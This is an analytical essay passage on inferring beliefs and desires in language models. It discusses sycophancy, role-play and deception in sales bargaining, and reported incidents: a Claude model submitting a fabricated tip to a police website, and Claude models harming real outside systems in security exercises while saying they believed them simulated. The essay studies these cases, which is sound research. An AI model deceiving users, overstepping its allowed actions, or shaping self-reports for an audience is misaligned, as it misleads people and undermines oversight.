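Decision theorists describe an uncertain situation as a set of states, which are the ways the world might be. Here there are two, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. An option's expected value depends only on the product of credence and value in each state, so if one goes up, the other can go down to match. Start with credences *P* and values *U*, and pick any other credences *Q* that give no state zero probability. In each state *s*, define new values by:

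*V*(*s*, *x*) = *U*(*s*, *x*) × *P*(*s*) / *Q*(*s*)

where *x* is the outcome. Then *Q*(*s*) × *V*(*s*, *x*) equals *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *x*) in every state, every option keeps its old expected value, and the new agent makes exactly the same choices as the old one.

Suppose a chatbot has credence 0.8 that the user's claim is true and 0.2 that it is false. If we swap these credences, we must multiply the chatbot's values by 4 in the state where the claim is true and by 1/4 in the state where it is false. The table adds a third reply, "I'm not sure", which is worth 0.6 to the original chatbot in either state.

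| Reply | Original values (true, false) | Expected value at credence 0.8 | Rescaled values (true, false) | Expected value at credence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 1, 0 | 0.8 | 4, 0 | 0.8 |
| "I'm not sure" | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4, 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Disagree | 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0, 0.25 | 0.2 |

Adding more replies would not help, since the rescaling applies to anything one might add, including bets on the answer. New evidence does not help either. Suppose both chatbots see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, and update correctly. The credence of 0.8 falls to 0.5, so agreeing and disagreeing are each worth 0.5. The credence of 0.2 falls to 1/17, so agreeing is worth 4 × 1/17 and disagreeing is worth 1/4 × 16/17, both of which equal 4/17. The same evidence therefore makes both chatbots indifferent. An experimenter can keep adding evidence until a model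 changes its reply and still not know the model's credence at that point.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gives the classic method for deriving credences from choices. Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected value with a particular set of credences. But the credences are unique only if we also stipulate that an outcome has the same value in every state. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the game theorist Robert Aumann objected with the example of a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. The man may prefer a bet that pays if she lives only because money would mean little to him if she died, so his preference would not show that he expects her to survive.

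Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, found a way to recover credences by also considering what the person would prefer if the states had certain stated probabilities. They assume that the person's values are the same in the hypothetical choices as in the real ones. For the chatbot in the table, we would ask which reply it would prefer if the claim had an even chance of being true. With the original values, it is indifferent between agreeing and disagreeing. With the rescaled values, agreeing is worth 2 and disagreeing 0.125. The hypothetical question can therefore distinguish two chatbots that no ordinary choice could. Experiments that state the payoffs in the prompt partly use the same idea. But the chatbot has to answer the hypothetical question according to its own values, and a sycophantic one may give whatever answer it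 thinks the researcher wants.

On the rescaled values, the chatbot cares sixteen times as much about being correct when the claim is true as when it is false. Sycophancy may make this plausible, though it would be bizarre for most subjects, and an interpreter who looks for sensible desires can fairly prefer the original values. A chatbot that rejects a true claim contradicts a user who was right, which users resent, whereas one that accepts a false claim agrees with a user who may never find out. A model trained on people's ratings of its answers could plausibly come to care much more about avoiding the first mistake than the second. The rescaled chatbot in the table is roughly like this, since it thinks the user is probably wrong but agrees in case the user is right.

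### Why dogs are easier

People who interpret animal behavior mostly avoid this difficulty because they start with a good idea of what animals want. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda appeal to the biologist's short list of feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, which covers most situations well enough. In the Sydney example, this would be like knowing *w* in advance and being able to tell which side of the threshold the credence must be on.

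No such list exists for language models, and researchers dispute whether models have drives at all. In post-training, developers reward answers that people like, so a desire for approval is a less far-fetched candidate than a desire to predict text. But these rewards don't establish how large *w* is, or that the model wants approval rather than having learned habits that used to earn it.

A model's beliefs may change with the prompt a researcher uses to test them, whereas we have no reason to think a dog stops believing there is food in the cupboard when its owner changes her tone of voice. If the chatbot says "Canberra" in a new conversation, this is good evidence of what it believes when nobody is insisting, but rather poor evidence of what it believed when it agreed about Sydney. Questioning it inside the original conversation has a different problem, because a chatbot determined to please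 the user would keep agreeing about Sydney however the question was phrased. Smith and colleagues think that questioning usually reveals what a model believes if its answers stay consistent when the question is rephrased, but that it may fail when the model is keeping up a lie.

A third possible explanation is that the chatbot agrees out of conditioned habit, which requires neither a belief about Sydney nor a plan to please. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that whining gives its owner a false belief, but more likely it has learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical, since a dog that carries on regardless is probably following a conditioned habit. Their machine equivalent is a model trained to give wrong answers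 whenever the user's name is Alice. It is hard to believe that such a model is trying to get Alice to think anything in particular.

A similar test would work for the Sydney chatbot. The user could first say that she enjoys being corrected and is annoyed by people who give in. If the chatbot wants to please her, it should then hold firm about Canberra. If it gives in anyway, a desire to please would not explain why, but the test would leave open whether it habitually apologises after any objection or has come to believe her.

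Models are in some ways easier to experiment on than animals. Experiments on animals are hard to repeat, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, and it is often uncertain how complex an animal's thinking is. Researchers can return a model to exactly the same point in a conversation a thousand times and change one word each time. But they have no known desire against which to calibrate the results. They might instead train a belief into the model and then work out what it wants. One way to train in a belief is to continue the model's training on invented documents in which the chosen claim is true. Smith and colleagues had high hopes for this sort of method but ended up less impressed, partly because researchers still have to check whether the model acquired the belief. The technique sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible, and checking raises the original problem of identifying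 a model's beliefs without knowing its desires.

All of this assumes that a model's replies are orderly enough for some pair of belief and desire to explain them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), treat that as an open question. They think the crucial issue is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal, and they find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. The effect of a casual tone on sycophancy is slight evidence against such stability, since it is hard to name a sensible goal that giving in to casual objections would serve better than giving in to formal ones.

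### A false tip to the police

A model may be no easier to interpret when it operates websites than when it only talks. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had set it to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

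Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of anyone. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms in general.

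Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) counts this kind of behaviour as submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. The company's interpretation, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, is that Claude appears to have "only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Anthropic added that its view might change with further analysis. The interpretation seems right as far as it goes. A request to get in touch, with no contact details, reads like filler, and a model that wanted to misdirect a murder inquiry could have done much better. (The empty fields prove little by themselves, since the ban on personal data would explain them.)

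But this is a claim about what the model wanted. It leaves open whether the model took the site to be real, in the sense that a detective might read what it sent. Let *r* be its credence that one would, and let *h* be how bad it considers sending the police a false report. It submits the form if completing the task is worth more to it than *r* × *h*. A model with *r* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.1 is fairly sure that the police will read the tip and barely cares, while one with *r* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.9 cares a great deal but thinks the form is practice material. The product is 0.09 for both, so they do the same thing whatever the task is worth. The model may also have formed no view and filled in the boxes because they were there. The phrase "randomly selected webpages" suggests real ones, so if the model considered the matter, it probably took the site to be real. Nothing in the tip shows that it did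 consider it. Fictional scenarios in deception tests raise the same doubt about whether a model takes its situation seriously.

Anthropic has had to correct its answer to a similar question about belief. In several security exercises, Claude models took harmful actions against real outside systems after being told that they had no internet access. In July 2026, Anthropic explained that the models believed the targets were part of a simulation, citing the fact that they often wrote this in their reasoning. In a fuller assessment in September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed. One model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This is a reason to treat its statements about its own beliefs as actions that it may choose partly for their effect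 on the audience.

For the September assessment, researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the setting was real did not meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This rules out both complete indifference to real harm and an aversion so strong that a modest doubt about the simulation would stop the model. The results still fit a range of belief-desire pairs, from a belief in the simulation that only overwhelming evidence could change to a fairly accurate belief combined with little concern about harm. Anthropic also found that separate copies of the model, shown individual pieces of the evidence without the preceding events, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. So the model could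 recognise what the evidence showed, but during the incident something biased its reading of the evidence or its reports of it.

Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour was easier to interpret. It recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the action, it went ahead much less often. Its belief about permission therefore partly explains its behaviour, because a model that did not care about permission would not have been deterred by the clues.

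Researchers could use the same method on the police tip by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 the form again with an added line saying that detectives read every submission. If it still sent the tip, it would be hard to maintain that it was concerned for the police and had merely mistaken the site for practice material. If it withheld the tip this time, that would suggest it had not taken the site to be real. But the added line would also remind the model that false reports do harm, and a model that had known all along that the site was real might stop for that reason.

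## A chatbot told to overcharge for cars: the model's belief or the character's

When a chatbot agrees about Sydney, it seems natural to attribute any belief it has on the subject to the chatbot itself. This is less natural when somebody has given the chatbot a part to play. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) imagine a malicious person who prompts a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth by misleading gullible buyers. In the *Nature* version, they also suppose that the model's weights encode the cars' true values. Suppose one car is worth $6,000 and the chatbot tells a buyer that it is a bargain at $9,000. A human dealer who said this would know that the car was worth less. With the chatbot, the belief that the car is worth less might belong to the model, only to the dealer it plays, or to nobody.

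### The dealer and his two buyers

The text that opens a conversation usually describes a character, and the model produces the most plausible continuation, which is whatever that character would say next. Shanahan and colleagues call this role play. They accept that the dealer knows what the car is worth and wants to cheat the buyer, but they don't think the model knows or wants anything. They also don't think the model has an honest voice underneath the dealer's, and describe it as "role-play all the way down".

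They still want to distinguish lies from other false statements, and propose doing so by the chatbot's behaviour. If a chatbot is making things up, its answers will vary widely when regenerated. If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, they will hardly vary. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep answering that France are the champions. A dishonest character's answers may vary just as little when regenerated, but they should change with the listener. Suppose buyer A knows the car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. A competent cheat will lie to A about the age and to B about the mileage. An investigator can expose the cheat by playing each buyer in a separate conversation.

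Besides catching a lie, this test can provide evidence about beliefs. A model could also produce a sincere dealer who thinks $9,000 is a fair price, and his sales pitch might match the cheat's word for word. But he would have no reason to tell A and B different stories. So if the stories are tailored to each buyer, the best interpretation of the pitch includes a fairly accurate belief about the car and another about what each buyer knows. The test doesn't settle whether those beliefs are the model's or the dealer's, because a model lying on its own account would tailor its stories in the same way.

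### Four accounts of the sales patter

Philosophers and AI researchers have used role play in several incompatible ways to explain what language models do. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung sort these accounts by what they imply about interpretation (whether attributing beliefs and desires to a model helps predict what it does), mechanism (what goes on inside the network) and scope (whether the account covers everything a model does or only some of it).

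They start with the parrot view, which isn't a role-play view but makes a useful contrast. Its name comes from "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that repeat patterns of linguistic form. On this view, attributing beliefs to a chatbot only misleads people, because current models, and perhaps all possible models, produce all their output by next-word prediction and have no mental states. So neither the model nor the character believes, or even quasi-believes, that the car is worth $6,000. This view is hard to maintain if the chatbot tells A and B different stories. Attributing to it a belief about the car's age lets someone predict what it will tell a third buyer, which is hard to do without attributing any beliefs. Defenders can still argue that such attributions are dangerous, but that is a different objection from saying that they don't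 help with prediction.

Berger and Dung find the simulator view in the 2023 role-play paper. It matches the parrot view on mechanism and scope but differs on interpretation, since beliefs can be attributed, but only to the character. On this view, the dealer believes the car is worth $6,000 in the way Hamlet believes Claudius is behind the curtain, and the model has that belief no more than the printed play has Hamlet's. Shanahan may no longer hold the view in this strict form. On his web page *Large Language Models*, he recommends caution about literal talk of belief but also mentions ways of developing these systems that would gradually make such talk legitimate.

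The persona selection view also attributes the beliefs to the character, but it includes a definite claim about mechanism. The network must represent what the dealer believes and wants in order to write the dealer's lines well, and those representations help produce the words. The view leaves open whether the network has beliefs of its own and whether persona selection explains everything a chatbot does.

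On the situational view, the model role-plays only on some occasions. On others, it acts on its own beliefs and desires, using different internal processes. Berger and Dung don't know of anyone who has explicitly defended this view, but they think much research on deception assumes it, including *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda. In one version of the view, nobody means anything by the role-played words. In the other, the model plays the part on purpose, as a human actor would, perhaps because it takes the prompt as an instruction to play along. The model itself can then believe that the car is worth $6,000 while it says $9,000.

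The human comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because the chatbot may be more like a salesman than an actor. An actor who plays a crooked dealer on stage deceives nobody, since the audience knows it is watching a play. But a man who takes a job selling overpriced cars really is a salesman, even if the sales talk embarrasses him and he drops it at home. If the chatbot talks to real customers and has some grasp that it is doing so, the situational view should probably count its sales talk as a lie told for an employer. Shanahan and colleagues admit that a user who has sent real money to a real bank account would find little comfort in learning that the chatbot was only playing a role.

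### What might stand behind the Assistant

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, is the fullest statement of the persona selection view. They argue that a network learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, and he writes a lukewarm one. To write this, the model has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know and what David wants. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the network, but sensible to attribute them to David and equally so to the Assistant.

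Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from odd training results. Models trained to write insecure code, with no explanation, may start expressing a wish to harm people. The effect largely disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would give each answer. Someone who adds security holes unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does it on request is only being helpful. They compare the second case to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. If they are right, training a chatbot on transcripts of overpriced sales should make its default character somewhat crooked, but if the transcripts include an instruction to play a crooked dealer, the training should mostly make it better at acting.

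They are much less sure how completely the Assistant's beliefs and aims explain what the system does. They describe a range of possibilities:

- At one end, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to further them. Researchers often picture this as a tentacled monster, a "shoggoth", behind a friendly mask. A milder variant puts a human-like actor behind the mask, who might distort the part for private reasons, like a Hamlet who works in a plea for higher actors' pay.
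- At the other end, the network resembles an operating system or a physics engine that runs a simulation with the Assistant inside it. All the aims are then the Assistant's. The engine no more uses the Assistant for its own ends than the laws of physics use people.
- In between, training might have added a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. It could pursue a crude goal, such as keeping users engaged, by switching characters, although no character has that goal.

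The middle possibility creates a difficulty for the car example. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice, who knows what happened but pretends not to. Or it could switch, whenever the subject comes up, to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who truthfully says he doesn't know. A car company's chatbot could work in the same way. Whenever a buyer asks about value, the mechanism might bring in a salesman who doesn't know what the car is worth. The weights would still encode $6,000, and the buyer would still overpay, but no character would be lying. If the network has no beliefs of its own, nothing in the system would believe that the car was worth less than the buyer paid. The A-and-B test might detect such a salesman, since he wouldn't know which facts to hide from whom.

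An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that a post-trained model does not simulate characters completely neutrally. They wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 an easy probability problem, which the model tends to like, if a coin landed heads, and asked it to help poison a city's water supply if the coin landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So the Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote as the user. This fits a network with preferences of its own, but as Marks and colleagues say, it also fits a simulation in which the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters.

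Something similar happens when models play fictional people. *ANIMASK* (2026) replayed forty books and scripts with six models in the roles. The characters remained recognisable, but the stories drifted from the originals. The models' default behaviour already covered most of what the characters called for, and it restrained them where the two conflicted. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that several features inside a model that bring out the Assistant remained active in other roles. One of them, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each of the four other characters studied. Such a model would probably still validate the buyer's worries about money while playing the dealer.

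These findings make it more plausible that the Assistant is playing the part of a prompted dealer, at least in post-trained models. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) likewise treats the Assistant as a privileged persona rather than one passing role among many. But a habit that restrains every character need not be anyone's belief or desire, and Marks and colleagues allow for the possibility that the model is like an operating system with a filter on its output. The original car example doesn't raise this issue, because Shanahan and colleagues were writing about a base model, which has no Assistant to play the dealer. They said it was unclear how further training affected their metaphor. The simulator view is strongest for base models, but almost every chatbot the public now uses has had a great deal of further training.

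### Mr. President

Berger and Dung identify two obstacles to finding out which account is right. One, which they call Similarity, is that a good role player behaves like the thing it plays. If the model is merely simulating a cheat, it will do what a cheat does in nearly every situation, so most observations will fit both interpretations. Looking inside the network doesn't automatically help. Researchers might find a pattern of activity that represents the price of $6,000 and steers the conversation away from it, but the pattern could be part of the model's picture of the dealer. (Some internal measures do change with the character, as the conversation about chakras will show.)

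The other obstacle is Ambiguity. "Role play" is a metaphor, and it predicts very little until someone specifies which role the model is playing, why, and what would make it stop. Someone who can choose the role after seeing the behaviour can explain any result, by saying that the chatbot is playing a dishonest dealer if it lies about the car and an honest one if it reveals the car's true value.

Both obstacles affect the secret service scenario in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro assures the President that the documents are safe. The reply addresses the user as "Mr. President" and includes a note that the agent is deliberately ignoring the demand for a yes or no. Its only reader is a researcher who knows he isn't the President, so the transcript is good evidence against an intention to mislead that reader.

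Gemini's reply is much weaker evidence about what is going on instead, because two explanations predict it equally. If Gemini is knowingly writing fiction because it thinks the prompt asks for some, it has a belief about its situation and a desire to obey. On the simulator view, Gemini has neither, and the reply includes stage directions because thrillers contain that sort of sentence.

To find out how Gemini interpreted such prompts, the researchers asked it for the most probable job of the person who would write them, which is less leading than asking whether a prompt is realistic. For the honesty scenarios, Gemini very often named an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer, which it seldom did for prompts collected from real developers. So Gemini can recognise an artificial scenario when asked about it. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show it had recognised this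 one while it was addressing the President.

A car sale has fewer of these clues, since haggling over a used car isn't obviously fictional. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had five models bargain against copies of themselves as buyer and seller, with one side sometimes knowing more than the other. For every model, the better-informed side scored well below 2 on a scale from 0 (an outright lie) to 4, where 2 was neutral. It rarely lied outright, and usually made misleading claims or withheld facts that would have helped the other side. Many human dealers do the same, so these tactics fit a simulated dealer, but an Assistant that disliked lying and had been told to get a good price would probably use them too. The models differed noticeably in honesty but hardly at all in how well they did from the bargaining. Dishonesty may still have helped the side that used it, since each model played both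 sides and the figures average over the two, so a dishonest seller's gains would largely be cancelled out by its copy's losses.

### A character that is never dropped

Chalmers answers the Similarity problem, as Berger and Dung report, by distinguishing playing a character from realizing it, which means really having the character's beliefs and desires, or at least the corresponding quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. If the chatbot always does what the dealer would do, describing it as only playing a dealer yields no predictions beyond those we get from describing it as a dealer. An interpretationist then has no reason to prefer the more complicated description, so the chatbot realizes the dealer and has the dealer's beliefs, including the belief that the car is worth $6,000.

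This seems right for an interpretationist, and it challenges the view that everything a chatbot does is role play. A representationalist can resist, because two systems that behave identically may still work differently inside. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) gives an argument of this kind but warns that it is far from conclusive. A model's behaviour in character seems to depend on an explicit representation of the character in a fairly small part of its internal activity. Human personality doesn't seem to work like that, and the model looks more like a person who keeps in mind the aim of playing somebody. But the argument is about how a character gets switched on, which may not show that the model is only playing a role. Few people would conclude that a man had been acting all his life if surgeons found a single spot in his brain that kept him cheerful and honest.

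Berger and Dung call it an open question how persistent a character must be, and counting lapses probably can't settle it. Suppose a chatbot stays in character as the dealer in 999 conversations out of 1,000 and in the other admits that the car is worth $6,000. The interpretation that it is a dishonest dealer correctly predicts 99.9% of the conversations. A real dealer might also feel guilty and tell the truth once in a thousand sales, and nobody would say that he had been acting the rest of the time. But if the chatbot's lapse came in the only conversation where the buyer typed "stop role-playing", the actor interpretation predicts it and the dealer interpretation doesn't. The test is therefore whether the lapses follow a pattern that only an actor would show, and even a rare lapse can reveal such a pattern if someone checks what prompted it.

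The answer also depends on which situations count. If they include everything the model might do, no prompted character is permanent, because a new system prompt would replace the dealer. But within one conversation, where the system prompt stays fixed and the buyer never says anything unusual, the model may never break character. Someone could therefore hold that the instance realizes the dealer while the model does not. Whether a conversation can have its own beliefs is also a question when two copies of a model disagree.

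The Assistant is more plausibly persistent than the dealer, because post-training builds it into the weights, but it isn't completely stable. Berger and Dung cite an experiment in which Lu and colleagues found that the internal markers of the Assistant persisted through coding and writing tasks but drifted during emotional or philosophical conversations. On Chalmers's test, a model might realize the Assistant when it debugs a program and come closer to merely playing it when a user wants to discuss loneliness.

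Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, measured something close to persistence. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the personas of ten historical figures and five general types from past eras, and collected claims that each person would have accepted but that are now known to be false. Darwin, for example, would have believed that an invisible ether carries light. They presented such a claim as the model's own statement and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After ordinary training on 300 answers in character, the models passed 98% of checks on who they were but defended the person's beliefs only 14% of the time. Models trained with a longer procedure, which used a written statement of the character's outlook and reflections in the character's voice, defended the beliefs 62% of the time. They also reasoned from those beliefs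 in answering a related question 70% of the time, compared with about 35% after the simpler training.

A model can give the character's name and birthplace correctly nearly every time yet abandon the character's opinions at the first objection, which looks like playing. The more thorough training produced something that behaves more like a person with those opinions. A classifier that the researchers trained to read truth from the model's internal activity also moved slightly in that direction. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones, its scores for the character's false beliefs rose by 0.05 after the simpler training and 0.12 after the longer training. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore describe a spectrum from playing to realizing, and their results don't identify a point where one becomes the other.

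Comparing the dealer with Darwin requires care because Darwin was sincere and the dealer is not. A dealer who admits under pressure that the car is worth $6,000 has stopped lying but hasn't changed his belief. To test whether the chatbot had realized a dishonest dealer, we would have to see whether it kept the dealer's desire for the buyer's money when lying no longer worked, for instance by trying to sell the expensive warranty.

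*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) counts a model's statement as false if it contradicts the Assistant's default belief, even when it fits the persona. This is a practical choice, since users see the same wrong information whatever produced it. Under this rule, "it's a bargain at $9,000" counts as false, and nobody has to decide who holds the belief. The rule is sensible for protecting buyers, but as a theory of belief it would assume the point in dispute, that the Assistant's beliefs stay in place while the dealer talks. Earlier lie detectors, which read a model's internal activity, mostly failed on such role-played falsehoods, so it isn't safe to assume that what they measure stays in place during role-play.

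### Telling the dealer to be honest

Berger and Dung propose that researchers should state in advance what each role-play account predicts. For example, if a model deceives only because it thinks it has instructions to play along, it should stop as soon as someone unambiguously tells it to be honest. The message "You can stop roleplaying now", which almost always made Gemini give up its assigned identity, is roughly this test.

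A buyer could type the same words and ask what the car is really worth. If the chatbot answers $6,000, the dealer character was not permanent, and the hypothesis that the chatbot is a determined cheat loses a good deal of support. But several other explanations all predict that answer. An actor would have stepped out of the part. On the persona selection view, the Assistant would have replaced the dealer. On the simulator view, a truthful answer is the most likely continuation once somebody has called off a game. The answer is therefore better evidence against genuine deception than for any one account of the role play.

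The customer's wording also matters. A customer who says "Stop role-playing" presupposes a game and invites the chatbot to leave it. But customers say "Please be honest with me" to real dealers too, and a competent dishonest dealer would reply that he is being completely honest and $9,000 is a fair price. A chatbot that gives that reply may be a liar or a very good simulation of one. It may also be following the system prompt because it has learned to rank a developer's instructions above a customer's.

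An instruction from the developer avoids this last problem. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) includes a sales task in which six models, as sellers, answered five factual questions from a scripted buyer. The models had the product's true specification, its known defects and the marketing claims. The system prompts ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, and all six models obeyed the prompts that forbade it. This is evidence against a strong desire to cheat buyers whatever the developer says. But a model that is equally willing to lie or be honest for an employer would also have obeyed.

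### Commissions and reputations

The other behavioural test compares what makes the chatbot deceive more. If the model itself has a goal, Berger and Dung expect its behaviour to depend more on incentives, meaning how much a lie would advance that goal. If it is simulating a character, its behaviour should depend more on how the character is described and how often such characters appear in its training text. In the car example, one could vary the incentive and the description independently. The chatbot's employer would earn a large commission on the sale in half of the conversations and almost nothing in the rest, and the system prompt would describe either a family garage known for fair dealing or a dealer known for cheating. A chatbot that overcharged whenever the commission was large, whatever the garage, would look more like an agent with an aim of its own, while one that responded only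 to the garage's reputation would look more like a simulator.

Existing results come close to this design but don't quite match it. Zaman and colleagues compared the effects of incentives, of instructions and of how useful manipulation would be. The instructions ranged from forbidding manipulation, through more prosocial or more selfish goals, to permitting it, so they partly describe a character and partly give orders. In the sales task, neither incentives nor instructions mattered much, with average effect sizes of 0.010 and 0.026, against 0.087 for product quality. Quality is partly an incentive too, because a seller has more reason to mislead when honest answers about a poor product would lose the sale. But quality also changes which facts the seller has to report and how far they differ from the marketing claims, so a model that merely repeated the marketing would score worse on bad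 products even if it had no motive to mislead.

A bargaining game gave a different result. Two copies of a model divided 100 tokens in proportion to the value each reported for them, and the researchers varied the penalty for overstating it. The penalty had an average effect of 0.250, compared with 0.112 for the instructions. In a game about contributing to a common village fund, the instructions had the larger effect, at 0.168 compared with 0.054 for the incentives. Applied mechanically, Berger and Dung's test would classify the same models as agents in the first game and simulators in the second.

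That might be correct, since the situational view allows for it. More likely, the tasks differ in how clearly they state the incentives. The bargaining penalty is a number that directly reduces the model's score, while the incentives in the village game are mostly described in words. The models' dishonesty rankings also varied across five of the tasks, with an average correlation of only 0.055. The model that was most manipulative in debate was the least manipulative in sales. A general desire to mislead people would presumably show up in more than one setting, so this is some evidence against attributing one to any of the models. Berger and Dung expect this sort of incoherence from systems that merely switch between roles, but people can also be dishonest in one setting and scrupulous in another.

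Defenders of the role-play explanation can reply that dealers care about commissions, so a good simulation of a dealer will respond to them too. Berger and Dung accept this and suggest removing from the training text everything written by the kind of character the model might be imitating, training a new model on the rest, and checking whether it still overcharges. If it did so about as often as before, imitation would be a poor explanation, and a desire of the model's own would be a better one. Training a large model twice is expensive, and it would be difficult to remove every dishonest dealer from so much text. Even then, the new model might well be able to imitate a dishonest dealer by combining what it had read about honest dealers and dishonest politicians.

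## A game of twenty questions: a character whose beliefs were never filled in

The dishonest car dealer has a definite belief about the price, whoever that belief belongs to, but a character can also claim to have something in mind when nothing definite is there. In an example from Shanahan and colleagues, a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot. The user tells it to think of an object without naming it, asks some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. When the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits the answers equally well.

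Someone who had thought of an object at the start would not do this. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never chose one. It generates each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones, and they describe the objects that still fit as existing in "superposition" until the chatbot names one.

### Four objects and a hundred replies

Suppose the chatbot has said that its object is not alive, is bigger than a football, belongs indoors and uses no electricity. That leaves only four objects it is at all likely to name. The user regenerates the final reply 100 times and gets a piano 52 times, a bookcase 27 times, an armchair 15 times and a bathtub 6 times.

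Every regeneration starts from the same weights and the same text, so whatever the network had computed before the final question was the same each time. The chatbot may have had a piano in mind and then switched to another object, but it must have switched in 48 replies out of 100, although nothing differed between the replies except the random choice of words. The hidden piano then explains very little, because a mere tendency to say "piano" would produce the same numbers.

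If the chatbot had not chosen an object, its statement that it had was false. But calling the statement a lie would mean attributing to the chatbot a belief that it had chosen nothing, and the game provides no evidence of such a belief. On the role-play account, the chatbot says it has thought of something because a player would say so at this point.

The remaining interpretation is that nothing was ever chosen and the model only had a probability for each object. The piano's probability, estimated from the 100 replies, was about 0.52, give or take roughly 0.05. If the user had then asked "Is it made for sitting on?", a chatbot that answered in line with its probabilities would say yes 15% of the time, which would leave only the armchair. After a no, the piano's probability would rise to 0.52/0.85, or about 0.61. Either answer would help determine what the object will be.

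These probabilities are not credences, because there is no object for the model to be unsure about. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.52 is unsure about something that is true or false anyway. The model's 0.52 is more like the chance that a diner who hasn't ordered yet will have the fish. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, call this sort of thing a preference. They asked small Qwen models for a number between 1 and 30, and Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.79 among the valid answers. A user who regenerated that model's answer three or four times might well see only 17 and conclude that the model had chosen the number beforehand.

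### Looking for a hidden choice

A model that has one number in mind and answers honestly will say yes to that number and no to every other. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested for this by telling 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. They inserted a standard reply saying that the model had done so, then asked in separate conversations whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times each. A model's rates of saying yes to the ten numbers should add up to 1, whichever numbers it tends to choose. For eleven of the models, the total was below 0.05, and seven of those never said yes to any number.

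A total near 1 does not prove that the model chose a number, since with ten numbers, a model that answered yes at random one time in ten would also score 1. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty, so the 1.085 looks like a coincidence. A total of 0 does not prove that the model chose nothing either, since it might have picked 7 and then denied it. Denial is a poor explanation for the 2.18, however, because the model must often have answered yes to numbers it had not picked.

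These totals are also evidence that the model doesn't have a single probability for each object. If it did, and answered accordingly, its totals would be 1 as well. Instead, it has a probability for each possible reply to the next question. The probability that it says "seven" when asked for its number can differ from the probability that it says yes to "Is it seven?"

Contradictions in long games are weak evidence that a model hasn't chosen an object. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions about its secret object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games, and in only 21% even when they told it the object at every step. Most of the contradictions probably come from mistakes in comparing objects, which a model can make whether or not it has chosen one.

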